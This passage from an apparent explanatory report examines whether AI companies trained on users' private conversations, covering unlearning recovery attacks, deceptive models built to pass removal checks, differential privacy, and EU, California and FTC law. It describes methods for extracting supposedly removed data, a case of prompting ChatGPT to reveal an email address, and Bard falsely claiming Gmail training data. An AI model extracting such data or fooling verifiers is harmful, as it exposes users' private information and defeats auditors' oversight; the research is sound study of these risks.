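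After one of these treatments, the model answered questions about the removed postcodes with nonsense. The researchers then restricted each character to a letter or digit, as the postcode format required, and recovered up to 97% of the postcodes by taking the *least* likely character at each position. This worked because the treatment had pushed the correct characters to the bottom of the model's ranking, where they were as easy to find as at the top. The method recovered nothing from a model retrained without the details, so it was not simply guessing well.

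Another treatment taught the model to reply with refusals such as "I don't know". The model's average error on birth years was 82% of the maximum, but fell to 3% when the researchers restricted its answers to valid years and took the most likely digits.

The postcode test covered only five of the invented people, and the model had memorised every answer word for word. The method also would not transfer directly to a mathematician's draft proof, which has no fixed format to narrow the search. Still, a nonsensical answer, like a failed extraction, is poor evidence that the information is gone.

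Compressing a model sometimes restores knowledge that was removed from it. Companies often quantize models, which means storing the weights with fewer digits, to make them cheaper to run. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) cites an earlier finding that quantization recovered up to 83% of the supposedly removed knowledge. The paper explains that unlearning may change each weight in a model with 8 billion weights by around a millionth, while the steps between the rounded values are hundreds of times larger. Rounding therefore returns many weights to the values they would have had without unlearning.

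The effect is not universal. Hu and colleagues recovered little by quantization alone, and *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) describes a method that consistently reduces recovery. An auditor should still test the quantized model if the company uses that version.

An auditor can also briefly retrain the altered model on related material and measure how quickly the knowledge returns. The final score means little, because any capable model will eventually learn what it is taught. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) explains that recovery suggests the knowledge remained only if the altered model relearns faster than a model that never saw the text and received the same retraining. For a private draft in a leading model, that comparison model is missing, which is also why membership tests are so difficult.

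Exact retraining avoids these problems, but anyone who keeps the old model may be able to extract more of the removed data by comparing it with the retrained one. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, retrained models without a tenth of their fine-tuning data, then tried to extract the removed texts, given the first half of each. For Phi-1.5, a small model from Microsoft, the retrained version alone completed 0.4% of the removed news and book passages exactly, and the old version alone completed 10.1%. Using both versions and exaggerating the difference between their predictions raised this to 22.4%. For the larger Llama 2 7B, the figure rose from 38.4% with the old version to 43.8% with both.

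Privacy is therefore a reason to destroy old checkpoints after a removal. But an inspector needs those checkpoints to reconstruct a training run, and they may be the best evidence left in a dispute about past training. A company could resolve this by giving them to an outside custodian before deleting its own copies.

### Fooling the verifier

The recovery experiments assumed that the company had at least tried to make the model unlearn the data. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of verification methods, considers a company that has not tried. Such a company controls the training data, the logs and the finished model, so it can prepare any of them to pass the check it expects.

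In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) tested checks for data removal on image classifiers altered to answer as though they had forgotten certain training data, while the internal processing that held it was left intact. Checks that relied on the models' answers wrongly confirmed removal in 97.0% of cases when the removal request covered a whole category of images, and in 97.7% when it covered individual images.

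Zhou and colleagues also built a check that compares the internal activity of the old and new models on the disputed data and on similar data that should remain. It rejected more than 99% of the deceptions and was correct on 98.9% of category requests and 94.9% of individual requests overall. The check requires both models, and anyone using it must trust the system that reads out their internal activity. Nobody has shown that it works for a single conversation in a large language model, which leaves a much fainter trace.

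### Limiting influence in advance

With differential privacy, a company limits the influence of every record before training, so there is less to remove. A common method caps how much each record can contribute to a training step and adds random noise to the total. If the training procedure *A* satisfies the guarantee, then for every record *x* and every set *S* of models,

Pr[*A*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε · Pr[*A*(*D* ∖ {*x*}) ∈ *S*] + δ,

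and the same holds with the two probabilities exchanged. This is the inequality for certified unlearning with the removal step left out. A model trained this way therefore already satisfies that standard for any one record, at the same ε and δ, if the company does nothing.

*Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes ε as the privacy budget, where smaller values give more protection but require more noise. The term δ allows for a small failure of the guarantee. Developers usually set δ well below one divided by the number of people in the data, because a larger value could permit a procedure that occasionally exposes someone's entire record.

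With ε = 2 and δ = 0, *e*^ε is about 7.4, so no test of the model can multiply or divide the odds of inclusion by more than that. If the probability of inclusion was 10% before the test, the strongest possible positive result would raise it to 45%, and the strongest possible negative result would lower it to 1.5%. At a false positive rate of 1%, no test could have a detection rate above 7.4%.

The guarantee also limits how much the draft could raise the model's chance of solving the mathematicians' problem, which is what matters most to them. If that chance was 1% without the draft, it could be at most 7.4% with it. Because this allows a sevenfold increase, a company that wanted to come close to claiming "no influence" would need a much smaller ε. At ε = 0.1, the chance could rise only to about 1.1%. The guarantee also does not show that the draft was excluded in the ordinary sense, because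 the company may have trained on it.

### What counts as one record

The strength of the guarantee depends on the unit it protects, which may be a sequence of tokens, a conversation or a user. If it protects each conversation at ε = 2 and a mathematician discussed the same lemma in two conversations, the limit for both together is *e*⁴, or about 55. For ten conversations it is *e*²⁰, or nearly 500 million, which is no practical protection. A guarantee for each sequence protects long conversations even less, since one conversation may fill many sequences.

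*Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) uses the prompt as its unit of privacy, and other researchers have developed user-level guarantees for fine-tuning. A user-level guarantee would suit Buckmaster's year of drafts much better, but the company has to know during training which records came from the same user, so it cannot unlink them from one another beforehand. Buckmaster and Alpöge both put drafts into Codex, so the guarantee would have to cover two users, and the limit at ε = 2 would again be about 55.

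Unlike most other evidence, the guarantee carries over to later models. Later processing cannot weaken it unless the protected data is used again. If a teacher model has the guarantee, a student model trained on its output has it too, even if the output restates a user's argument in new words. The guarantee also covers synthetic exercises if the company generated them with a protected model and did not write them directly from user conversations.

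Google's VaultGemma, which has a billion weights, was the largest openly released language model trained entirely in this way when it appeared in 2025. *VaultGemma* (2025) acknowledges that the model is less capable than models trained without the protection. In a test of factual accuracy reported in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), VaultGemma scored 43.2% on topics in AI and 39.5% in science, compared with 51.9% and 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size. The noise may not account for the whole difference, because VaultGemma was trained on data from the Gemma 2 series, which is a generation older than Gemma 3.

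## What the law makes a company show

Shen and colleagues found no current transparency policy that requires an AI company to tell people whether a particular text was in its training data. European and American laws impose narrower duties. Some require the company to prove something to a regulator or a user, while others require whoever accuses the company to provide the proof.

The main rules come from two European Union laws, the *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) and the AI Act, from a California law on training data, and from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers. A user can also sue.

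| Legal route | Who has to prove or disclose something, and to whom | What they have to show | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR accountability | Company, to a regulator | It handled personal data lawfully | Able to demonstrate it |
| GDPR access request | Company, to the user | Whether it is processing the user's data, with a copy | A full answer, normally within a month |
| Claim that a model is anonymous | Company, to a regulator | Nobody can get personal data out of the model | Likelihood "insignificant" |
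| AI Act and California summaries | Company, to the public | What kinds of data it trained on | A general summary |
| FTC deception case | FTC, to a judge | The company misled consumers about something important to them | More likely than not |
| Private lawsuit | User, to a court | The company used the data and broke a legal duty | More likely than not |

### A European user's right to an answer

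The GDPR covers personal data, which is any information about an identified or identifiable person. Article 5(2) requires a company to follow the law's principles and "be able to demonstrate compliance". A regulator can therefore ask OpenAI to show that it had a lawful basis for training on someone's conversations, without the regulator first having to prove that it had none. But a company that trained on a conversation lawfully can meet this duty by saying so and explaining the legal basis, so a company has to prove that it excluded a conversation only if that is its defence.

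The GDPR protects people in the EU when a foreign company offers them a service. Thom works in Dresden, so the GDPR almost certainly covers his conversations with ChatGPT. Buckmaster works in New York, so to be covered too, he would probably have to show a connection between his data and OpenAI's operations in Europe.

Under Article 15, Thom can ask whether OpenAI is processing his personal data. If it is, OpenAI has to give him a copy and tell him the purposes, the recipients and how long it expects to keep the data. It has one month to answer, or three if the request is complex. If it refuses, it has to explain why and tell him how to complain to a regulator or go to court. Sellke's one-line email would fall well short of these requirements as a reply to a formal request, but Thom's question was informal, and nothing public shows that he has made a formal one.

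Even a complete answer might not tell Thom what he wants to know. OpenAI would have to state its purposes for processing his data, which could include improving its models, but Article 15 does not mention naming the models or the training runs. The article also concerns data that "are being processed". If a company trained on a conversation in June and deleted the dataset in August, it could argue in September that it had nothing left to confirm.

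Article 17 gives users a right to erasure in some circumstances, for example if the processing was unlawful. Requesting erasure could be a mistake in a dispute over past training, because it could delete the copy in the dataset that serves as evidence. Article 18 lets users request restriction instead, which means the company keeps the data but can use it only for limited purposes, such as a legal claim. A user can request this if the processing was unlawful, or if the company no longer needs the data but the user needs it for a claim.

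### Whether a lemma is personal data

These rights apply only if the conversation is personal data. A company could reply that a lemma is about fluids, not about the person who typed it, and that after unlinking nobody can tell whose it was.

The EU's highest court considered similar arguments in a case about a failed Spanish bank, Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board, the EU body that deals with failing banks, had invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form. Several of the people affected complained that the Board had not told them Deloitte would receive their data. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), a press release on the case known as EDPS v SRB, summarises three findings:

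- Opinions express a person's thinking, so they are "necessarily closely linked to that person". The regulator did not have to examine their content, purpose or effects to decide that they related to their authors.
- Pseudonymised data is not personal data for everyone in every case. It may not be personal for a recipient who cannot identify the authors.
- The duty to inform people depends on whether the organisation that collected the data could identify them at the time, not on whether a later recipient could.

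The case concerned the data protection rules for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* points out that the GDPR defines personal data and pseudonymisation in the same words.

The finding on opinions helps the mathematicians. The same court had already ruled in Nowak, in 2017, that a candidate's written exam answers were personal data. A mathematician's suggestion that a fixed cutoff should shrink over time expresses a judgement in much the same way. It would be much harder to argue that an exercise a model wrote from the lemma still relates to the mathematician.

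The finding on the duty to inform matters for Project Lily, in which contractors read masked conversations. When OpenAI collects a conversation, it knows whose account the conversation comes from. It would therefore have to tell European users about such recipients even if no contractor could identify anyone.

The ruling leaves more doubt about unlinked conversations in a training dataset. According to the legal journal eucrim, pseudonymised data may remain personal for the organisation that collected it, even if the recipient cannot identify anyone. OpenAI could argue that unlinking goes further than pseudonymising because it destroys the connection to the account. But until the user deletes the original chat, the company can compare it with the unlinked copy and trace the copy back to the account.

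The law in this area may change. The European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October. According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the states want to keep the existing definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation. They still had to negotiate with the European Parliament, and on 17 November the German news site netzpolitik.org's page *Digitaler Omnibus* listed the changes as still planned. This package is separate from the amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July.

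### Article 11 and a mathematician's drafts

Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a company does not have to keep or collect identifying details just so that it can comply with the regulation. If it can show that it is unable to identify a person, that person loses several rights, including access, erasure and restriction. The rights return if the person supplies information that makes identification possible. For Thom, the process could work like this:

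1. He asks for access to every copy of his conversations, including any in training datasets.
2. OpenAI gives him the chats in his account. If it replies that it cannot tell which unlinked records are his, it has to demonstrate this.
3. Thom sends the exact text of his conversations, with proof that they came from his account.
4. OpenAI searches its datasets for that text, allowing for masked names.
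5. If a record matches, OpenAI knows whose it is, and his rights apply to that record.

IAPP's *Article 11 GDPR processing data that does not require identification* describes a similar sequence in a case involving a government ministry. The organisation must first tell the person clearly that it cannot identify them, and the person can then offer more data.

A company would be most likely to resist the search in step 4. It could argue that Article 11 frees it from processing additional information just to comply with the GDPR, and that searching an enormous dataset for one person counts as such processing. But the exception for people who supply details would mean little if the company could refuse to use those details. Under the GDPR's preamble, a company also should not refuse to take such information. It is unsettled how large a search this requires.

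Article 11 also affects OpenAI's promise not to re-identify unlinked records, which has an exception for cases "required by law". If the GDPR obliges OpenAI to match drafts supplied by a user against those records, the exception applies, and OpenAI could no longer cite the promise as a reason not to search.

The GDPR does not specify how closely a record must match or how thoroughly the company must search before reporting that it found nothing. If Thom doubted the answer, he could complain to a regulator, which has the power to inspect the data. The company would need a lawful basis to use the submitted drafts for anything other than answering the request.

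### When a model counts as anonymous

A model may still contain personal data after the company has deleted the dataset. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* deals with this question. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, adopted the opinion in December 2024 at the request of the Irish regulator.

The opinion explains that information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights, even if the developer never meant the model to reveal it. A model trained on personal data is therefore anonymous only if two things are very unlikely for every person in that data:

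- someone extracting that person's data directly from the model
- someone obtaining it through queries, whether or not they meant to

Regulators have to consider every method that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. They may accept less testing for a model that only employees can use than for a public one. This could apply to OpenAI's unreleased mathematical models.

The company has to supply the evidence. The EDPB lists documents that a regulator should ideally look for, including risk assessments, the precautions taken for each source of training data, and reports of who tested the model, when and how. The tests could cover membership inference and the extraction of memorised text, but passing them shows only that the model resists those attacks. If the regulator cannot confirm from the evidence that the company took effective measures, it may conclude that the company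 has failed in its duty of accountability.

This standard is demanding, but meeting it does not prove that conversations were excluded from training. A company could train on all of Thom's conversations and still have a model that resists every reasonable attempt to extract them.

A finding of anonymity could even weaken his position. According to the EDPB, if a company trains a model on personal data unlawfully but then shows that it has made the model anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to running the model, as long as running it involves no personal data. The training would still have been unlawful, but that should not affect whether running the model is lawful.

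### What public summaries leave out

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025, and the duty took effect that August. The Commission gained the power to fine providers a year later. In the template's section on user data, a provider has to state whether it trained on people's interactions with its models or with its other services, and describe those services in general terms.

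If a provider truthfully answers "no", then no user's conversations were used in training. If it answers "yes", an individual user learns almost nothing about their own conversations, because the template does not ask which ones the provider selected. The duty applies only to models that a company places on the market, so the internal model behind the Navier–Stokes proof would not normally need a summary unless OpenAI released it.

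California's law, AB 2013, took effect at the start of 2026 and applies to generative AI that a company offers to the public. Developers have to post a summary of their training data on their websites. It must cover the sources of the data, whether the data includes personal information, how the developer processed it and when it was collected. A precise collection date could support the argument from dates. However, after industry objections, legislators reduced the requirement from "a description" of the data to "a high-level summary".

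Shen and colleagues compared the first disclosures from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and judged none of them specific enough to guarantee that personal data is protected. OpenAI's is short and lists "information that our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate" among its sources, along with synthetic data. Google acknowledges that some of its datasets include personal information. Anthropic gives the most detail. xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets.

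Shen and colleagues identify three fallacies in policies of this kind. The first, which they call the specification gap, is that the required information does not match the policy's purpose. To find out whether a model was trained on their data, people would need the right to submit a document and get a yes or no, which the researchers call membership access. They cannot find this out from a summary of categories. Even with a yes or no, someone would need to check the answer against the actual training data.

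Enforcement is weak because nobody reliably checks what companies publish. Shen and colleagues compare this to American food labels. In 1994, the Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of the products it had sampled misstated their vitamin A and C content, but between 1998 and 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. California's AB 2013 does not name an enforcement agency, though the state's attorney general can probably sue under the Unfair Competition Law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private plaintiffs would have to show that the failure to disclose cost them money. A company may therefore risk less by saying too little than by publishing details that expose it to a copyright or privacy suit.

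Finally, there is an impact gap, because disclosure does not necessarily change what companies do. After the United States tightened its rules on labelling sesame as an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, because companies faced less risk from reporting too much than too little. An AI company can similarly protect itself by stating that its datasets "may include" personal information. This statement is hard to disprove, but it does not help a mathematician find out what happened to one conversation.

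### What the FTC can demand

The FTC Act bans unfair and deceptive business practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions, whether or not the company meant to mislead them. The FTC has to prove deception, but it also expects companies to have a reasonable basis for factual advertising claims before they make them. If that rule applied to OpenAI's statement that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's prompts to have influenced its system, OpenAI would need to have had evidence for the statement when it made it. The rule may not apply, because OpenAI was answering journalists' questions about a research result. Buckmaster could complain to the FTC but could not sue under the Act, which does not allow suits by individuals.

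The FTC has sometimes made companies delete models as well as data. In 2021, it settled with Everalbum, a photo storage company that it accused of misleading users about face recognition and of keeping photos from deactivated accounts. Everalbum had to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos and videos. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms built with data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without parental consent. Both orders were based on the data having been used in development, so the FTC did not have to show how much any one photo or record had changed a model. Both cases were settled, so no court decided whether the agency could have imposed the same remedy on a company that contested it.

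In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC can use subpoenas to obtain records that no user could see, but it generally keeps them confidential unless it brings a case. No public information connects the inquiry to the mathematicians' conversations.

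### The fight over 20 million conversations

In an American lawsuit, each side can require the other to hand over relevant evidence, a process called discovery. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023, and courts have since combined its case with others brought by newspapers and authors. The publishers asked for ChatGPT logs, which record what users typed and how the chatbot answered. According to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025), the Times first asked for 1.4 billion conversations.

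By mid-2025, the publishers were asking for 120 million logs. eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered To Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that OpenAI proposed 20 million instead, because a smaller sample would be easier to de-identify but still useful for statistics. The publishers agreed. After finishing or nearly finishing the de-identification, OpenAI proposed to search the sample by keyword and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work.

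On 7 November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over all 20 million conversations in the sample, and in early December she declined to reconsider. She questioned why the company had de-identified the whole sample if it never intended to produce it. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026.

OpenAI argued that 99.99% of the conversations were unrelated to the case and that handing them over would expose the private lives of people who weren't involved. In a letter quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025), the company wrote that no court would make Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages.

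The judges found that even conversations without any newspaper text were relevant. OpenAI's defence is fair use, which depends partly on whether ChatGPT's answers compete with the original works, and a broad sample could help show whether they do. Lee (2026) explains in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* that Judge Stein accepted users' privacy interests as "sincere" but thought three safeguards protected them well enough: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the de-identification, and a protective order that limits how the recipients can use the material. Judge Stein also distinguished the logs from wiretapped phone calls, because users had sent their words to OpenAI voluntarily.

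Only the publishers' outside lawyers and their technical experts may see the logs. Bloomberg Government reports that they cannot disclose the data without permission or use it commercially. Ryan Kriger, a former FTC privacy attorney, told the outlet he could not imagine the lawyers trying to re-identify anyone. These safeguards mainly address the risk of recipients misusing the data, not the information that remains in it after masking.

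The dispute revealed facts that are not in OpenAI's published policies, such as that it had kept tens of billions of consumer logs. It also gave the opposing side's experts a sample to analyse, so they did not have to rely on the company's description. A court can also enforce its orders, whereas a user who emails an awkward question may get no reply.

But the logs are evidence of what ChatGPT produced, not of what OpenAI trained it on. OpenAI stored every conversation in the sample, but it might have done so whether or not it used them for training. OpenAI drew the sample at random from personal accounts between December 2022 and November 2024, so the sample cannot include the conversations that Buckmaster, Alpöge and Thom are asking about.

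Court orders can also require a company to keep conversations that users have deleted. In October 2025, OpenAI was still keeping some chats from April to September of that year for the Times case, in a separate store that it could use only to meet legal obligations. The company said that the order to preserve chats had not changed users' choices about training.

### Suing over the training itself

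Discovery can include training data when the lawsuit is about training. Shen and colleagues mention another copyright case, Tremblay v. OpenAI, in which a court allowed data owners to inspect a developer's training data. They warn that an inspector without technical expertise might search only for exact strings and miss reworded text.

Users have begun to sue over the use of their chats. The class action over Project Lily concerns contractors reading conversations, but another proposed class action is about training. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs* summarises the allegation that OpenAI took sensitive data from millions of young users without valid consent and trained its models on it. If the case proceeds, the plaintiffs would have good reason to ask how OpenAI selected conversations for training and how it identified children's accounts. The answers could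 reveal much more about which conversations were included in training than the 20 million logs can.

An individual plaintiff would still have to show that their text was more likely than not in the training data. A membership test would rarely be enough for a text that the model was trained on only once, so the plaintiff would need the company's records.

To get those records, the plaintiff must first bring a claim that a court will not dismiss. This could be difficult for a user whose settings allowed training, as Thom's did until 29 June, because proof that OpenAI trained on the conversation might show only that it did what its terms permitted. As a European user, Thom could still make an access request without alleging that OpenAI did anything wrong.

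## What follows from answering one user

As far as the public record shows, OpenAI answered Buckmaster and Thom voluntarily. When a company tells one person that it excluded their conversations from training, other users can ask for the same assurance, and those who get no reply may suspect that their conversations were used. No AI company appears to have said publicly whether this affects which users it answers, so the companies' motives can only be inferred from their incentives and the replies they have given.

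### Legal precedent and users' expectations

A legal precedent is a court decision that other courts follow on the same question, so a company's reply to a customer does not create one. If OpenAI told Buckmaster that it had searched for all his drafts and found none, no court would have to order a search for anyone else's. But if the reply proved false, Buckmaster could use it as evidence against OpenAI, and the FTC might consider it deceptive even if the company had made an honest mistake.

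When a company voluntarily tells one user whether their conversations were excluded from training, it shows that it can check, at least for a user in that position. The next user can then reasonably expect an answer too, and ask why the company won't check for them.

OpenAI raised the issue of precedent in a different dispute, the New York Times case, when it objected to an order to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations. In a letter of 12 November 2025, it called the order a "dangerous precedent" because anyone suing an AI company could then demand tens of millions of conversations "without first narrowing for relevance" (quoted in Willison, 2025). That objection was to giving an opponent other people's chats in bulk, so it is no argument against telling users about their own. It did not persuade the court, and the order stood.

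The order did not bind other courts either, because federal trial judges don't have to follow each other's decisions. But Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, told Bloomberg Government that he "absolutely" expected similar requests in other chatbot lawsuits. Litigants ask for what others have obtained even when a court doesn't have to grant it, and users may likewise ask for what another user received.

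### What silence reveals

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate papers published in 1981, explained why a seller's silence can be a sign of poor quality. Suppose that sellers know the quality of their goods and can prove it for free, and that they may stay silent but cannot lie. Sellers with the best goods will disclose their quality, because buyers would otherwise assume it was average. That lowers the average among the silent sellers, so the next best gain by disclosing too. This continues until only the sellers with the worst goods are silent, so buyers are right to assume that a silent seller's goods are of the lowest quality.

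Users worried about training hope to hear that their conversations were excluded. If a company proves exclusion when it can but never admits inclusion, getting no answer is evidence of inclusion. Suppose that 1,000 people ask about their conversations, and that the company trained on those of 200 of them. It proves exclusion to 90% of the other 800, or 720 people, and gives the remaining 280 no answer. Since 200 of those 280 were included, the probability of inclusion for someone who gets no answer is 71%, compared with 20% before they asked.

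More generally, if *p* is the share of askers whose conversations the company trained on, and *c* is the share of the others whom it clears, then

Pr[included | no answer] = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)).

With *p* at 20%, the result depends heavily on *c*:

| Share of excluded askers the company clears | Probability of inclusion after no answer |
|---|---|
| 99% | 96% |
| 90% | 71% |
| 50% | 33% |
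| 10% | 22% |
| None | 20% |

The company has to be able to tell that it excluded someone, and it also has to reply. If it could clear 90% of excluded askers but answered only one email in ten, *c* would be 9%, and silence would raise the probability only to 22%. This is why an unanswered email to a large company is usually weak evidence.

The calculation also assumes that the company never admits to including a user's conversations. If it admitted 90% of inclusions and confirmed 90% of exclusions, silence would leave the probability at 20%. OpenAI could often admit inclusion without admitting a breach of its terms. *“We Don’t Train on Your Data” Is a Promise* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, has already written that the company uses feedback and de-identified data to improve ChatGPT and Codex, and that every other company that builds language models does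 so too.

Finally, the asker needs a rough estimate of *p*, because the 20% in the example is invented. Someone with a business account should start much lower, and someone who left training switched on should probably start higher.

How much a company's silence reveals therefore depends on the question. 9to5Google (2024) reported in May that OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, would not say whether the company had trained its video model, Sora, on YouTube videos. A company can be expected to know whether it used a source as large as YouTube, so his refusal to answer was fairly strong evidence. But a company may have no way of finding one unlinked conversation, so its silence about that is much weaker evidence.

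Many readers missed this difference in September. A summary of Buckmaster's statement, reproduced by eChai and viewed 263,000 times, ended with his question about training and the words "no answer". Kevin Bryan, an economist at the University of Toronto, publicly called the insinuation about training unfair. The lack of an answer was poor evidence, because a researcher on a phone call may not have known what was in the training data. Two days later, the company said it could not rule out such training.

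### The answer one user got in 2023

OpenAI had given at least one user an individual answer before. *My CCPA Dialog With OpenAI* (Breunig, 2023) reproduces Breunig's whole correspondence with the company's support staff. In February 2023 he cited the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) and asked what personal data about him was in the training data. The act gives the state's residents a right to know what a company has collected about them, and the company has 45 days to answer, or 90 if it explains the delay.

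OpenAI first told Breunig that it had excluded his "organization's data" from training, which he had not requested. In April it wrote that it had searched the training data for his "verified personal data" and found nothing. Breunig had not verified any data, so he asked what it had searched for. A month later, OpenAI said it had searched for his first name, email address and user ID.

Breunig then got ChatGPT to produce his email address with a prompt template he had found on a forum, and pointed out that the address was in Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages that OpenAI had trained on. The staff replied within 12 minutes that a model could guess an address made of an initial and a surname, and that OpenAI might have used a version of Common Crawl that didn't include his. On 25 May, 101 days after his request, they confirmed that the address was not in the training dataset.

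Breunig suspected that nobody had searched. The emails don't establish this, since OpenAI already had his address and could have searched for it without verification. OpenAI's explanation of the guess is also plausible. But Breunig could not check either claim, and the search, which was for an email address, would have missed any conversation in which the address was masked.

The April reply listed OpenAI's training sources as public web content, licensed content and material from human reviewers. It omitted users' conversations, which a Canadian investigation report published by British Columbia's privacy regulator, OIPC BC, lists as another source. The two documents may concern different models, but the omission shows how an answer to one user can mislead if that user does not know which model it covers.

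### The case for refusing everyone

A company that answered nobody would reduce *c* to zero, and nobody could learn anything about a particular user from its silence. It would also keep its data selection methods private. If it did answer users, they could compare replies. If they found that it had cleared everyone who wrote after 1 July but few who wrote earlier, they could work out roughly when it froze its data.

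Privacy is another reason, because to check an unlinked conversation, a company may have to identify its author, which OpenAI has promised not to do unless the law requires it. Such promises are common. ConductAtlas' *De-identification and Aggregate Data Use*, a machine-written summary of OpenAI's policy, reports that 273 of 343 platforms have this kind of provision on de-identified data.

The number of requests could also be a problem. If one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million users asked each year, and each request took an hour, the company would need about 50 full-time staff, which it could easily afford. If one in 100 asked, it would need 5,000. Automated searches would be cheaper, but someone would still have to confirm that each person making a request had written the text.

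Mistakes are harder to avoid when many users ask. Suppose that 90,000 people ask, the company trained on the conversations of 20% of them, and its search misses 5% of that group. It would wrongly tell 900 people that their conversations were excluded, and any of them might later find evidence that it was wrong. The company could reduce its legal risk by reporting what it searched for and found, instead of declaring that it had excluded the user's conversations.

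A uniform refusal is hard to maintain, however, because the company has to stay silent even when the truth would clear it. It will be most tempted to make an exception when a well-known person publicly accuses it and it has evidence to the contrary. After that exception, other users can infer more from the company's refusal to answer them. Competition adds pressure, since users could compare the company with a rival that answers.

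### "Neither confirm nor deny"

American government agencies have long faced this problem. Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can request an agency's records, but sometimes just confirming that a record exists would reveal a secret. In the 1970s the CIA used a ship called the Glomar Explorer to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. When the journalist Harriet Ann Phillippi requested records of the CIA's efforts to keep the story out of the press, the agency refused to say whether any existed, a reply lawyers still call a Glomar response.

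The "neither confirm nor deny" response works only if an agency uses it consistently. If an agency said "no records" whenever it had none, and "neither confirm nor deny" whenever it had some, the second reply would reveal that it had records. An agency can also lose the right to use the response once officials have acknowledged the fact in question. In 2013 a federal appeals court rejected the CIA's refusal to say whether it had any records about drone strikes, because the president and other senior officials had already discussed the strikes in public.

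OpenAI would have trouble adopting this approach now. It has already denied using Buckmaster's recent prompts, so if it refused to discuss Alpöge's, people would want to know why.

A company also has a weaker case for refusing to answer than an agency does. An agency usually withholds information to protect national security or somebody else's privacy, and a court can review its reasons. The user is asking about their own conversation, so once the company has confirmed who they are, answering does not expose anyone else. Refusing mainly protects the company, and no court reviews the refusal unless the user has a legal right to an answer.

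### Statements that cover every user

A company can sometimes answer everyone at once, which avoids both the privacy problem and a pattern of replies that reveals information. In March 2023, Google's chatbot Bard generated a reply stating that its training data included Gmail. Willison recounts that this was a hallucination and that Google firmly denied it. The denial applied to every Gmail user, and Google could make it without searching for anyone's emails. Willison still could not reassure his readers about such worries in general, because the companies behind the leading closed models would not disclose their training data.

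A company can make a blanket denial only if it excludes a whole category of data. OpenAI can make one for business accounts that have not opted in, but not for personal accounts.

A public summary of training data also doesn't distinguish between users. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2 September 2026) describes the model's data by type, so Thom cannot learn from it whether OpenAI used his chats. It does state that Astra is "not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model". If that is also true of the internal version that found the non-sofic group, that version did not inherit weights from an older model that might have trained on his conversations. It could still have learned from an older model's output.

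### The case for answering

Users with the most valuable work often have the most to lose, and they can take that work elsewhere. Wu argues that a customer who wants to know what happened to one session can only ask the provider and decide whether to believe the answer. A contract may let the customer sue, but it doesn't let them inspect the provider's systems. He recommends using a model on one's own computer for confidential work and sending a leading model only the abstract question. Wu concedes that local models are weaker and that a well-run provider may protect data better than a researcher's laptop does. A company that refuses to answer will therefore keep some customers, but it may stop receiving their best ideas.

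A more specific reason to answer a user is that they may deserve credit. In August, according to eChai, the mathematician Stephen Miller complained that OpenAI's sphere-packing result relied on his 2016 paper, and accused the company of "running roughshod" over earlier work. Anyone can read his paper and judge that complaint, but if an idea came from a private conversation, only the company may be able to find out. The user therefore cannot get proper credit unless the company checks and answers.

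OpenAI offered Buckmaster and Alpöge credit. TNW reports that Bubeck's first message promised the pair "all the academic accolades", and that Altman said OpenAI had offered to let them announce first and to make Buckmaster lead author of a rewritten proof. Buckmaster says he declined both offers. These offers do not settle whether the pair's drafts were used in training. If the drafts had contributed to the proof, OpenAI would owe the pair acknowledgement.

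A company cannot refuse all users uniformly, because the law requires it to answer some of them. The GDPR's right of access normally rules out "neither confirm nor deny" as a reply to a formal request. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a study of six AI developers' privacy policies, notes that all six have to comply with the CCPA when they serve Californians. A company that refused everyone else would therefore still have to answer many people in Europe and California.

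### How OpenAI's replies differed

OpenAI has neither refused everyone nor answered everyone in the same way.

| User | How the question reached OpenAI | What OpenAI said | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breunig, 2023 | Formal request under the CCPA | His email address was not in the training dataset | How thoroughly it had searched |
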